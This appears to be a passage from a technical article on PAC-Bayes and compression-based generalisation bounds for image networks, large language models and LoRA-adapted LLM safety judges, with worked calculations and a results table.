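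Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for real networks in 2017 by searching for the distribution Q that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained bounds for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, by compressing trained networks. It describes its bounds as far from tight, and considers a network with 10% training error and 30% test error that could be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved. The formula above gives a bound of 37% for that network, and 94% if the code is ten times that size. By 2022, a better compression method had lowered the bound for one ImageNet network, MobileViT, to 40.9%.

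### Language models and tokens as sample points

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as independent sample points. But *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A non-vacuous document-level bound requires compressing the model more than 100-fold, and the compressed GPT-2 variants write ungrammatical text.

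Counting tokens gives a far larger sample, but tokens in a text depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues handle this dependence with a martingale argument. For a fixed model h, they take each token's expected loss given the preceding text and subtract its actual loss. Each difference has mean zero given that text, even though the differences are not independent. Azuma's inequality bounds sums of such differences just as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent ones, and the weighted union bound then covers all models. The loss also needs an upper limit, so they mix the model's prediction with a small share α of the uniform distribution over tokens.

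They obtained non-vacuous bounds on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens for LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, compressed only by storing each weight in 2 to 4 bits. A rough calculation shows why the bounds are non-vacuous. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model's description is 97 billion nats long, and the square root in the bound is 0.20. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and α = 0.1, the loss has a range of 18 bits, so the complexity term is 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits per token for random guessing.

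The theorem bounds the loss averaged over the contexts in the training data, with only the next token redrawn, which is a narrower quantity than the loss on new text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because the next token remains quite uncertain given its context. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

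Finzi and colleagues replace Azuma's inequality with a version of Freedman's inequality that uses the variation of the loss measured on the data. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, plus a negligible confidence term, and let V be the vocabulary size. The largest term in the bound is C·log V, instead of the multiple of √C that Azuma's inequality gives. In their worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, and stores 3 bits per parameter, so C is about 1/9. The training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds 1.8, for a total of 3.8 nats. This is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for random guessing. The method is ordinary parameter counting, which succeeds here because there are now more training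 tokens than parameters.

The bound was evaluated on Pythia, a family of openly published models, starting at 70 million parameters and using 4 bits per weight. The 12-billion-parameter model was excluded because its compression failed. The bound improved with model size because the loss varied less and rounding the weights did less damage. The largest term, about 1.5 nats, did not shrink, because it depends only on bits per parameter and parameters per token. This term is also much larger than the true generalisation gap, which is usually tiny when a model sees its data only once.

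A second measure of description length could lower that term for larger models. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender transmits the data piece by piece, using the current model as the code, and both train on each piece after it is sent. The extra length of this code, compared with one that uses the final model, estimates how much information training has put into the weights. For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It is larger than the direct count at the sizes tested, but if these trends continue, it should become smaller at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

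Some recent bounds are closer to being vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 bits, respectively, for guessing. Both bounds use a calibration set of size 200,000. With a set of 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous.

### Certificates for safety classifiers

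The tightest bounds so far are for small changes to a model that already performs well. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) adapts five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. It freezes the original weights and trains only an adaptor, a small set of extra parameters, so the description has to cover only the adaptor.

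In LoRA-GT, the most compact version, a model with 32 layers can have one trainable number per layer, each stored in 2 bits, and one 16-bit scale for all of them, which takes 80 bits in total. A prefix-free code needs 91 bits, or 63 nats. With 792 examples and a training error of 0.15, the PAC-Bayes bound would be about 0.34. The actual bounds are slightly higher, partly because the description must also include a random seed and the choice of settings. LoRA is the standard adaptor. The table shows the error rates and bounds at 95% confidence on the largest and smallest datasets tested.

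| Model | BeaverTails (300,567 examples): LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT bound | LoRA test error | Egida (792 examples): LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT bound | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.146 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.087 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.146 | 0.204 | 0.395 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.165 | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.173 | 0.361 | 0.087 |
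| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.382 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.360 | 0.097 |

On BeaverTails the bound is within 0.02 of the test error. Judges trained with ordinary LoRA are more accurate but have no certificate. Their bound is 1.000 in every case, because their adaptors take between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails. The size of the frozen model hardly matters, but the model must be independent of the certification data, so the guarantee would fail for a guard model trained on those examples.

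Held-out data would often give a tighter bound for a user who wants one number for one finished judge. Suppose someone holds out 158 of the 792 Egida examples and a LoRA judge errs on 10% of those 158. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.20 on its true error rate with 95% confidence, well below 0.36. Lamb and colleagues object that this uses up labels when they are scarce, and that a held-out bound does not show which properties of a model help it generalise. Theorems on rates serve a different purpose, and can do so even if their bounds are vacuous for every network in use.

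### What the exact minimiser leaves out

These certificates, like the uniform deviation bound, hold regardless of how the network was trained. Only the theorems on excess risk must assume an exact minimiser or include a term for the optimisation error, and this requirement affects the two kinds of network above differently.

The image networks of Li and Xu come close to satisfying the assumption, with training errors of 0.2% or less. But a large class has many exact minimisers, and a theorem about all of them has to allow for the worst. Li and Xu conclude that empirical risk minimisation alone guarantees nothing here. They prove an excess-risk bound for a different procedure, which minimises the training loss plus a penalty for the complexity of the individual network. In their experiments, mini-batch gradient descent with momentum had a similar effect without the penalty. After a short initial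 phase, the Riemannian Dimension fell by orders of magnitude during training. They observed this in two families of networks, and no theorem yet establishes when it must happen.

Language models finish training far from the minimum of the training loss. A model that sees each token once and ends with a training loss of 2 nats has not memorised its data, and nobody knows how low the loss could go with the same architecture. The optimisation error may be large, which would make an excess-risk bound uninformative. It may also partly explain the small gap between training and test loss, since a model at the minimum would have fitted more of the accidental detail in its training text.
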